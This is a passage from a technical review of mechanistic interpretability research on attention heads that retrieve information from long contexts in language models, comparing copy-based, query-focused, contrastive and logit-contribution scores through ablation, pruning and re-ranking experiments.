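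Zhang and colleagues, who propose the query-focused score, cite this study for the claim that heads found by copying have "limited cross-domain generalizability". The drop from 0.84 to 0.44 in Llama gives the claim some support. In that model, a list of heads from question answering would be a poor guide to which heads copy document numbers.

The study never varies the domain separately from the task. MDQA and MuSiQue both consist of encyclopedia-style paragraphs and require a short piece of text as the answer. SummHay has different documents and also requires a different kind of answer, so either change could be responsible when the similarity falls. Results on the artificial datasets suggest that the kind of answer matters more, because the similarity usually stayed above 0.66 when the text changed but the task did not.

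The MDQA and citation scores also come from different models, one fine-tuned on MDQA and the other on citations. Fine-tuning probably doesn't completely change which heads score highly, since further training changed the copy scores little in Wu and colleagues' comparisons. But some of the difference between 0.84 and 0.44 may come from training each model for its own task. Scoring one unchanged model on all three tasks would show whether it does.

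The formula changes as well for the insight heads. A measure of where a head attends and a measure of what it copies might disagree even on identical prompts, as they do here. The low similarity is better evidence that copying misses part of retrieval than that copy scores fail to transfer.

Zhao and colleagues also didn't compare any of these scores with scores from an ordinary needle test, and they masked each task's heads only on that task. Their results therefore can't show whether the heads that score highly on a needle test also score highly on question answering, or whether masking those heads would make question answering worse.

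A cleaner test would use one model and one formula, and vary the domain and the form of the answer independently. For example, researchers could score heads on news articles and financial reports, asking for both a name and a document number in each. If the domain matters, the highest-scoring heads should differ between news and finance even when both answers are names. If the form of the answer matters, they should differ between names and numbers within the news articles. Several later studies vary one factor while holding the other roughly constant.

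### Eight tasks on company filings

*Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks*, presented at ICML in 2026, keeps the domain fixed. Anand, Ilanyan and colleagues built eight fact-extraction tasks from 10-K filings, the annual reports that American companies submit to the Securities and Exchange Commission. They tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each task, they ranked the heads, ablated the top ones and measured accuracy on all eight tasks. This cross-task ablation covers all 64 combinations of source and target task for each model.

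Within each model, heads found on one extraction task were generally needed for the others too. This counts against the idea that every small change of task uses a different set of heads. The evidence is indirect for copy-scored heads, because Anand and colleagues ranked heads by a query-focused score, which uses attention from the question. All eight tasks also extract facts from the same kind of document, so the result is closest to Zhao and colleagues' comparison of MDQA and MuSiQue, which also found high similarity.

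Anand and colleagues tested whether the source tasks whose heads caused the most damage when ablated in one model also caused the most in another. After they controlled for the number of heads ablated, they found that these tasks mostly did not match, with the results for one model explaining at most 15% of the variation in another ($R^2$ of 0.02 to 0.15). The models agreed more on which target tasks were easily damaged ($R^2$ of 0.18 to 0.59).

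Some tasks are therefore fragile whichever heads one removes, so one has to compare the drop in any cross-task ablation with the average drop for that target task. Suppose that ablating the heads for any of the eight tasks lowers accuracy on auditors' names by about 60 points and on fiscal years by about 5. A 60-point drop on auditors' names after ablating the revenue heads would then be no evidence of a special link between revenue and auditors.

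Broad damage could also mean the ablated heads are important for nearly everything the model does. Anand and colleagues have some evidence against this from activation patching. Restoring the original outputs of the top-ranked heads recovered a substantial part, sometimes nearly all, of the answer's lost log-probability. Restoring random heads, the lowest-ranked heads or other heads from the same layers did not. The top-ranked heads therefore carry information about the answer itself.

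### Five languages

Patel and colleagues changed the language and kept the task the same. They translated the same three needles into German, Chinese, Swahili and Afrikaans, hid each one in Wikipedia text in its own language, and calculated the copy score on 600 prompts per language, including English. The low threshold of 0.01 makes the lists long, but the sharing is clear:

| Model | Heads that pass in any language | In all five | In only one | Average list for one language |
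|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 203 | 117 (57.6%) | 27 (13.3%) | 160 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 183 | 84 (45.9%) | 22 (12.0%) | 134 |
| Phi-3.5 | 212 | 88 (41.5%) | 55 (25.9%) | 139 |

The last column, calculated from their counts, makes the overlap look larger than the percentages do. A typical list for one language in Qwen has 160 heads, of which 117 (73%) pass in all five languages. The share is 63% for the other two models. If the lists were unrelated, fewer than one head would be expected to appear in all five. Patel and colleagues note a rough tendency for models with more non-English training data to share more heads across languages. Most of the single-language heads in Phi-3.5 pass only in English.

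The overlap is much smaller when the answer has to be in a different language from the needle. Patel and colleagues usually put the needle in English and prompted the model to answer in the target language. Since the output tokens no longer match the needle tokens, they had another language model align each output token with the needle token it translates. A head scores when its largest attention weight is on an aligned token. They call the high-scoring heads retrieval-transition heads.

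In Qwen2.5-7B, the top 15 transition heads and the top 15 copying heads have between zero and six heads in common, depending on the language. The top 50 of each have 25 to 30 in common, compared with about three for unrelated lists. Many heads therefore serve both tasks, but few of the strongest do. The top transition heads are mostly in the middle layers, while many of the top copying heads are near the end of the model, which resembles the split between insight heads and copying heads.

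The true overlap may be somewhat larger, because alignment errors add noise to the transition scores and make the two rankings look more different than they are. Only 67% of the alignments the language model proposed for translations from English to Chinese matched human annotation.

Patel and colleagues then masked 25 heads from each list on four benchmarks, with the question and the answer in the same language. The results for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over languages, are:

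| Benchmark | No masking | Random | Copy-scored heads | Transition heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM (maths word problems) | 60.7 | 52.0 | 38.9 | 6.7 |
| MMLU-ProX (multiple-choice reasoning) | 29.3 | 25.5 | 12.1 | 8.6 |
| MLQA (extractive questions) | 41.8 | 42.8 | 37.0 | 31.7 |
| XQuAD (extractive questions) | 31.7 | 33.3 | 26.4 | 24.7 |

Masking copy-scored heads does more harm than masking random heads on every benchmark, so by this measure the heads transfer across tasks. Masking heads found by translation does even more harm on average, although none of these tasks requires translation. On German extractive questions and Chinese multiple-choice questions, however, masking the copy-scored heads does more harm.

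Some of the additional damage seems to be to fluency rather than retrieval. Patel and colleagues took questions that Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly when intact but failed under both kinds of masking, and had a language model classify the errors. On German multiple-choice questions, 64% of the failures were incoherent text when transition heads were masked, compared with 13% when copy-scored heads were masked. In English, the figures were 31% and 10%. Some transition heads therefore seem to help the model produce fluent text in a given language, and masking them can make the model fail a task even if it has found the right information.

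### Text in images

Models that take images as well as text allow a similar comparison. To transcribe a sign or a scanned page, the model has to output words that appear in the prompt only as an image. The heads that do this are called OCR (optical character recognition) heads. Two studies tested whether these are the same heads that score highly for copying in a text needle test, and they reached opposite conclusions.

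*How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?* (2025) reports a Jaccard similarity of 0.347 between the two sets of heads in Qwen2-VL-7B and 0.133 in InternVL-8B, and calls the heads clearly distinct. *From Retrieval to Recognition* (2026), however, finds substantial correspondence in Qwen2-VL and Qwen3-VL. In Qwen3-VL, the top 20 heads for copying share 15, 15 and 13 heads with the top 20 for three transcription tasks, respectively. The rank correlations over all heads are between 0.81 and 0.86.

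The reported overlaps differ less than the conclusions drawn from them. Sharing 15 heads out of 20 gives a Jaccard similarity of 0.60, and sharing 13 gives 0.48. For two sets of equal size, a similarity of 0.347 means they share about half of their heads, and 0.133 means about a quarter. In a model with 784 heads, two unrelated lists of 40 would share about two heads, for a similarity of 0.03, so even the lowest figure is well above chance.

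The earlier study used a fixed threshold of 0.1 for both of its lists, so they differ in length, which may also have lowered the similarities it reports. *From Retrieval to Recognition* avoids this problem by also reporting the share of OCR heads that are in the copying set, which is 74% to 85% in Qwen3-VL. The evidence suggests considerable overlap in Qwen models, but InternVL may be different.

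*Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* tests attention heads on a task with no text to copy, in which the model locates the object that a description refers to. It ranks heads by how strongly they attend from the output to the correct region of the image. Masking the top 20 lowered accuracy by up to 80 percentage points, while masking random heads had little effect. The same heads also mattered for other visual tasks, including questions about attributes, spatial relations and counting, but a score based on image regions can't establish whether they would rank highly by copy score.

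### Spoken and displayed digits

*A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads* (2026) comes closest to separating the form of the input from what the model has to retrieve. It hides evidence in either the sound or the picture of recordings lasting 100 or 300 seconds, and compares the top 5% of heads for each. When the target is the same string of digits, largely the same heads retrieve it whether it is spoken or shown on screen. When the target is of a different kind, the set of heads is partly different. Which heads retrieve the target therefore depends more on the kind of target than on whether it is in the sound or the picture.

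Ablation supports the overlap. Disabling the top 5% of heads disrupted retrieval from both sound and pictures, with random heads from the same layers used as a control. This agrees with the results on languages and artificial data, where most of the high-scoring heads stayed the same despite large changes to the input, as long as the model still had to produce the same kind of output.

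## Scoring heads by attention from the question

If the heads that score highly depend on what the model has to output, one remedy is a score that does not use the output. The query-focused score, which Zhang and colleagues presented at the EMNLP conference in November 2025, uses attention from the question instead.

### How the query-focused score works

The score requires a set of examples, each with a question, a long context made up of separate documents, and a label marking the relevant ones (the gold documents). The model reads the context and then the question. For each token of the question, one adds up the head's attention weights on all the tokens in the gold documents. The sum of these totals, divided by the number of question tokens, is the head's score on that example, and the final score is the average over the examples:

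$$\text{query-focused score}(h) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{(q,\,D^*)\in T}\;\frac{1}{|q|}\sum_{t\in q}\;\sum_{j\in D^*}\alpha^{h}_{t,j}$$

Here $T$ is the set of examples, $q$ the tokens of the question and $D^*$ the tokens of the gold documents. *DySCO* (2026) restates the formula without dividing by $|q|$. This doesn't change the ranking of heads on a single example, but it would give long questions more weight in an average over examples.

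Suppose the gold document is "The ferry departed at dawn" and the question is "When did the ferry leave?". The table shows how much attention two invented heads give to the whole document from each word of the question.

| Head | When | did | the | ferry | leave | Sum | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

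Head A scores 0.20 whether the model answers "At dawn", "It left at sunrise" or "À l'aube". The head also doesn't need to put its largest weight on the document. If half of its attention goes to the first token of the prompt, as often happens, the rest still counts.

The main drawback of this score is that it requires labels for which documents are relevant. It doesn't require a correct answer or any generation, only one pass through the prompt. The formula also works for a needle test, with the needle as the only gold document, so one can calculate both scores on the same prompts.

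*DySCO* describes the resulting heads as looking things up by meaning rather than copying exact tokens, but the formula doesn't guarantee this. At the word "ferry" in the question, an ordinary induction head would attend to "departed", the word that followed "ferry" earlier, and this simple word match would raise its score. Ruling this out would require detection data without matching words, such as NoLiMa's. A head that reads the needle only while the model writes its answer also scores 0, even if it copies every word.

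### In-context re-ranking with all heads

The idea of measuring attention from the question comes from search. Search systems often collect candidate passages with a fast method, then use a slower one to improve their order, which is called re-ranking. In *Attention in Large Language Models Yields Efficient Zero-Shot Re-Rankers*, Chen, Jiménez Gutiérrez and Su (2024) place all the candidates in one prompt, followed by the search query. They rank the passages by the total attention each receives from the query's tokens, summed across all heads and layers, and call this in-context re-ranking.

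Some of that attention has nothing to do with the query. A head may attend more to punctuation, for example, or to passages in a certain position. To remove this attention, Chen and colleagues run the prompt again with "N/A" as the query and subtract the attention each token receives in that run. They also discard tokens whose corrected scores are abnormally low. In the ferry example, Head B's attention to the document is the same from every word, so it may not depend on the question. If the weight is also 0.10 with "N/A" as the query, Head B's corrected score is 0.

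The method needs only two passes through the model, and the second adds about 30% overhead because it can reuse computation from the passages. With Llama-3.1-8B, the method beat RankGPT, which prompts the model to write out a ranking, by 8.4 points when all queries are weighted equally but only 0.5 points when all datasets are. Most of the advantage therefore comes from a few datasets with many queries.

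Zhang and colleagues keep this procedure but use only the heads with the highest query-focused scores, which they call QRHeads. Their retriever, QRRetriever, averages the attention of 16 heads in models with fewer than 10 billion parameters and 32 heads in a 70-billion-parameter model, or 1–2% of all heads. They apply the "N/A" correction when ranking passages, but their formula for choosing heads doesn't include it. *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads* subtracts the attention measured with an uninformative question when choosing heads as well, which would remove Head B from the list.

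*CAFE*, which appeared in May 2025, a month before Zhang and colleagues' preprint, also selects heads by their attention from the question to the evidence documents.

### Which heads the two scores select

Zhang and colleagues found that in Llama-3.1-8B, the top 32 heads by copy score and the top 32 by query-focused score share 8 heads, and the top 64 lists share 32. The model has 1,024 heads, so two unrelated lists would share about one head in the top 32 and four in the top 64. The lists are therefore clearly related, but switching from one score to the other would still replace three quarters of the top 32.

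Part of this difference could come from chance variation in the examples. To measure that variation, Zhang and colleagues calculated the query-focused score on three separate sets of 128 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of questions people typed into a search engine. Any two of the top 64 lists share 51 to 53 heads in Llama and 50 to 57 in Qwen2.5-7B. New examples therefore change about a fifth of the list or less, compared with half when the score changes. But the comparison between the two scores also switched from needle tests to realistic questions, and Zhang and colleagues don't report how many heads the scores share on the same prompts.

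Shorter lists overlap even less. *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking* (Tran, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists the top eight heads by each score for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and in each model only one head appears on both lists. The query-focused heads are in layers 13 to 20 in Llama and 15 to 20 in Mistral, whereas the copy-scored heads range from layer 5 to 27 in Llama and from 12 to 30 in Mistral. Zhao and colleagues similarly found that the heads that find the relevant passage are concentrated in the middle of the model.

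### Pruning the heads

Zhang and colleagues then pruned each set of 32 heads from Llama-3.1-8B and ran the needle test. The model failed almost completely without the query-focused heads, but its performance fell much less without the copy-scored heads. The comparison favoured the copy-scored heads, because they were chosen using needle tests, while the query-focused heads were chosen using 70 questions about chat histories.

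In Qwen2.5-7B, removing the top 16 query-focused heads also hurt test performance more than removing the top 16 copy-scored heads. The gap narrowed with 32 heads removed. One possible explanation is that the query-focused score ranks the most important heads higher, but removing a longer list of heads chosen by either score disrupts performance.

The result is surprising because the needle test rewards recitation, which the copy score measures. One explanation is that the model must find the needle before it can copy it, and the query-focused heads find it. Copying heads may also be easier to replace, as token heads were when Llama-2-7B copied English words in Feucht and colleagues' tests.

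A less interesting explanation is that the query-focused heads are concentrated in fewer layers, so removing them does more general damage. In Li and colleagues' experiment with vision-language models, heads chosen by attention from the question mattered more than random heads from the same layers, which makes this explanation less likely. Testing the pruned model on arithmetic would help show whether the damage is general.

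### Whether the score or the data makes the difference

Zhang and colleagues changed two things at once, the score and the detection data. To separate them, they also calculated the query-focused score on needle tests. They compared the lists by using 16 heads from each to rank passages on two benchmarks:

- BEIR is a collection of search tasks from different fields, such as medicine, finance and fact-checking. Its measure here, nDCG@10, rates the first ten results from 0 to 100 and gives more credit for relevant passages near the top. For this experiment, Zhang and colleagues shuffled the passages first.
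- LongMemEval tests whether a chat assistant can remember earlier conversations, with about 115,000 tokens of chat history per question. Each document is one user message with its reply, and the measure is recall, the share of relevant documents among those ranked highest.

| Heads used | Detection data | Llama-3.1-8B: BEIR | Llama-3.1-8B: LongMemEval | Qwen2.5-7B: BEIR | Qwen2.5-7B: LongMemEval |
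|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | – | 37.5 | 59.8 | 19.9 | 57.2 |
| All | – | 42.8 | 73.2 | 22.6 | 67.1 |
| Copy-scored | Needle tests | 43.4 | 81.5 | 27.4 | 70.7 |
| Query-focused | Needle tests | 46.8 | 83.4 | 30.9 | 79.7 |
| Query-focused | Natural Questions | 47.5 | 83.9 | 31.9 | 80.2 |
| Query-focused | LongMemEval | 47.1 | 85.6 | 32.1 | 83.2 |

On BEIR, changing only the score adds 3.4 points in Llama and 3.5 in Qwen. Replacing the needle tests with Natural Questions then adds 0.7 and 1.0, so the new score accounts for roughly four fifths of the total improvement. On LongMemEval, the new score adds 1.9 points in Llama, and switching to LongMemEval data adds 2.2. In Qwen, the new score adds 9.0 and the data 3.5.

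Zhang and colleagues conclude that realistic data gives the best heads, but the table suggests that matching the data to the task matters more. Scoring heads on Natural Questions, which is realistic, improves recall on LongMemEval by only 0.5 points over needle tests in both models. The larger gains come from scoring them on other LongMemEval questions. The experiment also omits the copy score on natural questions, so it can't show how much better data would have helped that score.

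The LongMemEval figures need some caution because they don't fully match others in the same paper. The main results list 78.2 instead of 73.2 for in-context re-ranking with all heads in Llama, which would cut the lead of the copy-scored heads from 8.3 points to 3.3. For Qwen, an experiment on prompt length lists 77.0 instead of 83.2 for the query-focused heads, but the same 67.1 for all heads.

Heads selected by their copying scores outperform both random heads and the full set of heads in every column, although Zhang and colleagues doubt how well they transfer. Heads that copied a sentence about San Francisco are useful for finding old chat messages, so they transfer in the sense that they can be reused.

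Tran and colleagues ran an independent check on 15 BEIR datasets, using eight heads and 40 passages in the order the search engine returned them. Llama-3.1-8B averages 50.0 with copy-scored heads, 50.2 with all heads and 51.3 with query-focused heads. The query-focused heads still do best, but the differences are much smaller, and the copy-scored heads no longer beat the full set.

Both comparisons favour the query-focused score because they rank passages by attention from the question, which is what that score selects heads for. The copy score selects heads for what they do during the answer, but the comparisons use only their attention before it. A head that attends to the right passage only once the model starts to answer is useless for this ranking, though the model may depend on it. The pruning test avoids this bias because it measures what the model can do without the heads. It is therefore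 stronger evidence that the query-focused heads matter more, although it covers only two models and one simple task.

### New questions, domains and lengths

The 70 LongMemEval examples used to detect heads each require one fact, while the test questions, which exclude those examples, require several. With Llama-3.1-8B, QRRetriever places 85.6% of the relevant documents in its top five, compared with 78.2% when using all heads and 63.9% for Stella, a model built for search. Heads found on simple questions therefore also work on harder ones, at least when the documents are of the same kind.

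Zhang and colleagues used the same heads on CLIPPER, where a model checks claims about a whole book. The books average 90,000 tokens and 23 chapters, and each chapter is a document. Recall in the top three chapters was 93.7% with the selected heads, 89.9% with all heads and 83.3% with Stella. Moving from chat messages to novels changes both the text and the task, so this is a demanding test of transfer. However, using every head already worked well, which left little room for improvement.

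For BEIR, they chose the heads on 128 examples from Natural Questions and applied them to 11 datasets, including held-out questions from that one. In Llama-3.1-8B, the selected heads average 49.7 and all heads 48.5. Without Natural Questions itself, the gain is 0.9 points instead of 1.2. It is uneven across domains:

| Dataset | Subject | All heads | Query-focused heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | General knowledge | 53.7 | 57.2 |
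| TREC-COVID | Covid research | 73.3 | 76.7 |
| FiQA | Finance | 36.1 | 39.5 |
| SciFact | Scientific claims | 75.5 | 76.0 |
| FEVER | Fact-checking | 87.1 | 86.3 |
| Climate-FEVER | Climate claims | 25.2 | 24.1 |

Heads selected using general questions help with finance and Covid research almost as much as with general questions. They do slightly worse than all heads on both FEVER datasets, where the query is a claim to check rather than a question. SciFact queries are also claims, but the selected heads give a small gain there, so the FEVER results are only weak evidence that the form of the query matters more than its subject.

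The three sets of heads from different samples of Natural Questions give nearly the same BEIR results, from 49.7 to 49.9 in Llama and 44.2 to 44.5 in Qwen. A gain of about one point is therefore unlikely to depend on the choice of examples.

Zhang and colleagues tested transfer to longer prompts by choosing heads on prompts of 32,000 tokens and using them at 128,000 tokens in Llama and 64,000 in Qwen. For comparison, they also chose heads at each model's longer length. The search test combined Natural Questions and FEVER.

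| Heads used on the longer prompts | Llama: search | Llama: LongMemEval | Qwen: search | Qwen: LongMemEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 56.5 | 78.2 | 17.4 | 67.1 |
| Chosen at 32,000 tokens | 63.9 | 85.2 | 25.3 | 77.9 |
| Chosen at the longer length | 67.2 | 85.6 | 29.1 | 77.0 |

The heads chosen on shorter prompts keep most of the advantage over using all heads. Choosing them at the longer length adds another 3 to 4 points on the search test but makes almost no difference on LongMemEval. All of these tests are in English.

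### Attention to the wrong documents

The query-focused score adds up attention to the gold documents and ignores where the rest goes. Suppose Head C puts 0.30 on the gold document and 0.50 on a very similar but irrelevant one, while Head D puts 0.20 on the gold document and 0.02 on the irrelevant one. The score ranks Head C higher, although ranking the documents by Head C's attention would put the irrelevant one first.

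Tran and colleagues correct this with a contrastive score. If $s^+$ is the attention from the question to the gold document and $s_i^-$ the attention to irrelevant document $i$, the score on one example is

$$\frac{e^{s^+/\tau}}{e^{s^+/\tau}+\sum_i e^{s_i^-/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ is a constant that controls how sharply the score separates the documents. With $\tau = 0.1$, the value they use for Llama, Head C scores 0.12 and Head D scores 0.86.

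The task in Quora, one of the BEIR datasets, is to find duplicates of a question among many that look similar. The averages cover all 15 datasets.

| Model | Average: all / query-focused / contrastive heads | Quora: all / query-focused / contrastive heads |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 47.9 / 48.9 / 50.9 | 81.1 / 71.5 / 85.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.2 / 51.3 / 52.1 | 78.7 / 74.6 / 82.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 49.2 / 48.6 / 52.4 | 71.3 / 61.0 / 81.2 |
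| Granite-3.2-8B | 49.1 / 50.0 / 51.0 | 83.1 / 79.8 / 80.1 |

On Quora, query-focused heads do worse than all heads in every model. In Llama, they also do worse than copy-scored heads, which reach 80.1. None of the methods beats the search engine's original order, which scores 86.7. Tran and colleagues suggest that their general-purpose prompt is poorly suited to this task. Elsewhere, query-focused heads usually help, although their average in Qwen3-4B is below that of all heads.

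A long document can also collect more attention than a short one because its total is summed over its tokens. This is possible even though each query token's attention sums to one, which Chen and colleagues give as the reason in-context re-ranking avoids favouring long documents. Tran and colleagues tested for this bias on more than 4,000 examples in which the gold document was at most a fifth as long as the longest irrelevant one, and found that selecting heads reduced it but didn't remove it. Without the "N/A" correction, attention from all heads together favoured the gold document in only 31% of cases in Llama, and attention from the query-focused heads did so in 57%. The correction raised these to 59% and 68%.

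Tran and colleagues also checked whether the contrastive score selects the same heads in different domains. They repeated the selection on biomedical, scientific, financial and fact-checking data. At least six of the top eight heads stayed the same, and average BEIR results changed by no more than 0.3 points. The repeated selections are more direct evidence of overlap across domains than the BEIR results, which show only that one list remains useful. However, the contrastive score may be more stable than the query-focused one.

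### Finding a passage and using it

Zhang and colleagues also had the model answer from the selected documents alone. On LongMemEval, Llama-3.2-3B answered 28.1% of questions correctly with the full chat history and 48.6% with the ten documents that QRRetriever ranked highest. Keyword search raised accuracy to 44.9%, so most of the gain came from shortening the prompt.

On CLIPPER, the same small model's heads placed 94.6% of the relevant chapters in the top five. The model's accuracy with those chapters was 24.4%, slightly below its 25.2% with the whole book. The 70-billion-parameter Llama had a similar recall of 98.2% but an accuracy of 74.1%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that small models can find the evidence but are less able to answer correctly from it.

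The query-focused score measures only attention, so it doesn't show what a head writes. This doesn't matter for ranking passages, but a claim about how the model produces its answer needs other evidence. The pruning test provides some, as do the patching results of Anand and colleagues on company filings. Gema and colleagues tested a different attention-based score, which measures attention from the answer instead of the question. They found that it was less reliable at identifying the heads a model needs than a score that also counts what each head writes.

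## Scoring heads by what they write towards the answer

Logit-Contribution Scoring (LOCOS), which Gema and colleagues introduced in July 2026, measures how much a head's output from the needle raises the logit of the correct answer token. The token the head attends to doesn't have to match the answer.

### How LOCOS works

LOCOS needs a prompt, the position of the needle and the correct answer. The model generates its answer as usual, but the calculation uses only the steps where the model outputs a correct answer token $y_t$.

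At each of these steps, LOCOS calculates how much the head's write from position $j$, $o_{t,j}$, adds to the logit of $y_t$, using that token's unembedding row $u_{y_t}$:

$$\phi_{t,j} = u_{y_t}\cdot o_{t,j} = \alpha_{t,j}\,\big(u_{y_t}\cdot W_O v_j\big)$$

The contribution is large only if the head both attends to the position and writes something there that favours the answer. Researchers call this kind of calculation direct logit attribution. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) uses the same breakdown to compare how much two parts of a prompt contribute to the next token.

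The contributions from the $n$ tokens of the needle are then added up. From this sum, LOCOS subtracts the sum over the rest of the text, scaled down to the length of the needle. If there are $N_t$ positions in total, the two quantities are

$$\Phi_t^{+} = \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{needle}} \phi_{t,j} \qquad\qquad \Phi_t^{-} = \frac{n}{N_t-n}\sum_{j\,\notin\,\text{needle}} \phi_{t,j}$$

The subtraction cancels any contribution that a head makes equally from every position, so a head that raises the logits of common names regardless of what it reads would score about 0.

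The final score is the average difference over the set $A$ of all correct answer steps, from all tests in which the model's answer contains more than half of the correct words:

$$\text{LOCOS}(h) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{t\in A}\big(\Phi_t^{+}-\Phi_t^{-}\big)$$

Every step has equal weight, so a test with a three-token answer counts three times as much as one with a one-token answer. Scores can be negative.

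### Two worked examples

In Gema and colleagues' example of two heads that read "Eiffel Tower" when the answer is "Yuki", dividing each contribution by the attention weight shows what the head would write at full weight:

| Head | Attention weight | Effect on "Yuki" at full weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | about 0 | about 0 |
| B | 0.08 | 16.25 | 0.08 × 16.25 = 1.3 |

Head A's output is orthogonal to the direction that raises the logit for "Yuki", though it may matter for something else. Head B attends about a quarter as much as Head A, but it multiplies the odds of "Yuki" relative to an unaffected token by about 3.7 ($e^{1.3}$), ignoring the normalisation before the unembedding.

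A second example, also with illustrative numbers, applies the whole formula to one head. The needle makes up 12 of the text's 3,000 tokens. It contributes 4.7 to the logit of "Yuki", and everything else contributes 58.3. Scaled to 12 tokens, the 58.3 becomes 58.3 × 12/2,988, or 0.23. Subtracting this from 4.7 gives the head a score of about 4.5 at this step, although more than 90% of its total contribution comes from outside the needle. A high score therefore means that the needle contributes far more per token than the rest of the text, but the rest can still contribute more in total.

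### Ablation on NoLiMa

Gema and colleagues scored heads on NoLiMa, the needle test without matching words, using prompts of 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. They did this for six models: Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-32B, Gemma-3-12B, Gemma-3-27B and OLMo-3.1-32B. They then ablated each model's top heads and tested it on 800 other NoLiMa prompts. They measured performance with ROUGE-L, the share of the correct answer's words that the output contains in the right order. The answers are names, so the intact Qwen3-8B's score of 0.401 means it named the right character in roughly 40% of tests.

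The results for Qwen3-8B, which has 1,152 heads, are:

| How the heads were chosen | ROUGE-L with 5 heads ablated | With 50 heads ablated |
|---|---|---|
| LOCOS on NoLiMa | 0.321 | 0.000 |
| Copy score on needle tests | 0.406 | 0.292 |
| Copy score on NoLiMa | 0.428 | 0.337 |

With random heads ablated, the score stayed between 0.358 and 0.402. Ablating LOCOS heads also did more damage than ablating either set of copy-scored heads in the other five models. With 50 heads ablated, ROUGE-L was close to 0 in five of the six models and 0.077 in Qwen3-32B.

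The paper describes the ablation inconsistently. According to the main text, it replaces a head's query with an average one at each step of the answer. According to one appendix, it does this at every token position, and according to another, it sets the queries to zero. If the replacement also covers the prompt, some of the damage could come from disrupting how the model processes the text, as in Li and colleagues' masking experiments.

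Park and colleagues set the head's output to zero rather than replacing its query, because a head with a replaced query still writes something. They consider this a stricter test. Gema and colleagues ablated all the sets of heads in their comparison the same way, so the choice of ablation doesn't explain why LOCOS did better.

### Why new detection data didn't repair the copy score

When calculated on NoLiMa itself, with the same detection data as LOCOS, the copy score selected heads that mattered even less than those it had found on ordinary needle tests (0.337 in the table). Its poor result on NoLiMa therefore seems to come from the formula rather than from the usual recitation prompts. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' finding that changing the score improved passage ranking on BEIR more than changing the data did.

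The top head's average copy score falls from 0.97 on needle tests to 0.03 on NoLiMa. Gema and colleagues attribute the drop to attended tokens rarely matching the answer. Part of it must come from the score's denominator, though, because even a head that copies the name every time would score only about 0.11. Dividing by the length of the answer instead would raise the scores but hardly change the ranking.

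Tokenisation may also contribute to the failure. "Yuki" follows a space in the needle but perhaps not at the start of the answer, so the two may be different tokens. A head could then attend to the right name and still fail the check. LOCOS would still count the head if its output raised the logit of the version the model wrote. Comparing the text of the two tokens without the space would show how much of the failure comes from this difference.

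So the 0.337 is good evidence that the copy score, as Wu and colleagues define it, is unsuitable for NoLiMa, but weaker evidence that copying is unimportant there. The answer is a name from the needle, and some of the top LOCOS heads may simply copy it. LOCOS could help settle this because it gives a separate contribution for each position. If most of a head's contribution comes from "Yuki", the head is copying the name. A large contribution from "Opera House" would suggest that it connects the landmark with the person. Gema and colleagues' ablations don't separate the two, so calling all the selected heads non-literal goes beyond the evidence.

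### What the write adds to attention

Unlike the copy score, LOCOS counts what the head writes and doesn't require a matching token. To separate the effects of these two differences, Gema and colleagues built an attention-only control that replaces $\phi_{t,j}$ with the attention weight $\alpha_{t,j}$ and keeps the rest of the formula. The control measures how much more a head attends to the needle than to an average stretch of text of the same length, at the steps where the model writes the answer.

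| Model | Heads ablated | ROUGE-L, LOCOS | ROUGE-L, attention only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 0.000 | 0.148 |
| Qwen3-32B | 50 | 0.077 | 0.346 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 20 | 0.369 | 0.118 |

LOCOS also did more damage than the attention-only control in Gemma-3-12B, and the two were about equal in Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3.1-32B. In Gemma-3-27B, attention alone selected more damaging heads at both 20 and 50 heads. Including the write in the score therefore helps in three of the six models and hurts in one. Gema and colleagues say that the main benefit of including it is reliability. That is fair, because LOCOS caused severe damage in every model by 50 heads and the attention-only control didn't.

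On Qwen3-8B, more than half of the improvement over the copy score doesn't depend on what a head writes. Switching from the copy score to attention alone, on the same NoLiMa prompts, lowers ROUGE-L after ablation from 0.337 to 0.148. Adding what the head writes to the score lowers it further, to 0. Dropping the requirement for a matching token therefore seems to matter at least as much as looking at what the head writes.

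In an appendix, Gema and colleagues prove that LOCOS and the attention-only control agree if a head writes the same amount towards the answer from every position. This generally isn't true of copying heads, although they say it is. A head that copies "Yuki" writes towards "Yuki" when it reads that name and not when it reads "lives". Their derivation of the copy score as a special case of LOCOS assumes this difference. That derivation is more useful, because it shows that LOCOS and the copy score should agree when a head writes the token it reads, different tokens have nearly unrelated unembedding rows, and attention is concentrated on one position. These conditions are plausible for recitation, which is why the copy score can work well there.

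### The charge of circularity

LOCOS selects heads that raise the logit of the correct answer, so removing them is bound to lower that logit, and a critic could say the ablation results show only this. Gema and colleagues respond by ablating the 50 heads with the lowest scores, which they describe as contributing strongly to the answer from outside the needle. ROUGE-L stayed near its normal level, and they conclude that a contribution to the answer matters only if it comes from the needle.

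The lowest-ranked heads are a poor test of circularity. In the second worked example, the text outside the needle contributed 58.3 to the answer's logit. Even with a contribution that large and none from the needle, a head would score only −0.23 because of the scaling. A much lower score would require a negative contribution from the needle, which means the head reads the needle and lowers the answer's logit. According to the paper's appendix, such heads do get negative scores. Removing them should make the correct answer more likely, so the fact that performance doesn't fall isn't evidence for or against circularity.

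The control also depends on the claim that the bottom heads contribute as much, in absolute terms, as the top ones. The published distributions make this doubtful, because in every model a few heads have large positive scores and most of the rest cluster near 0. A better control would select the heads that contribute most to the correct answer from outside the needle, whatever they contribute from inside it.

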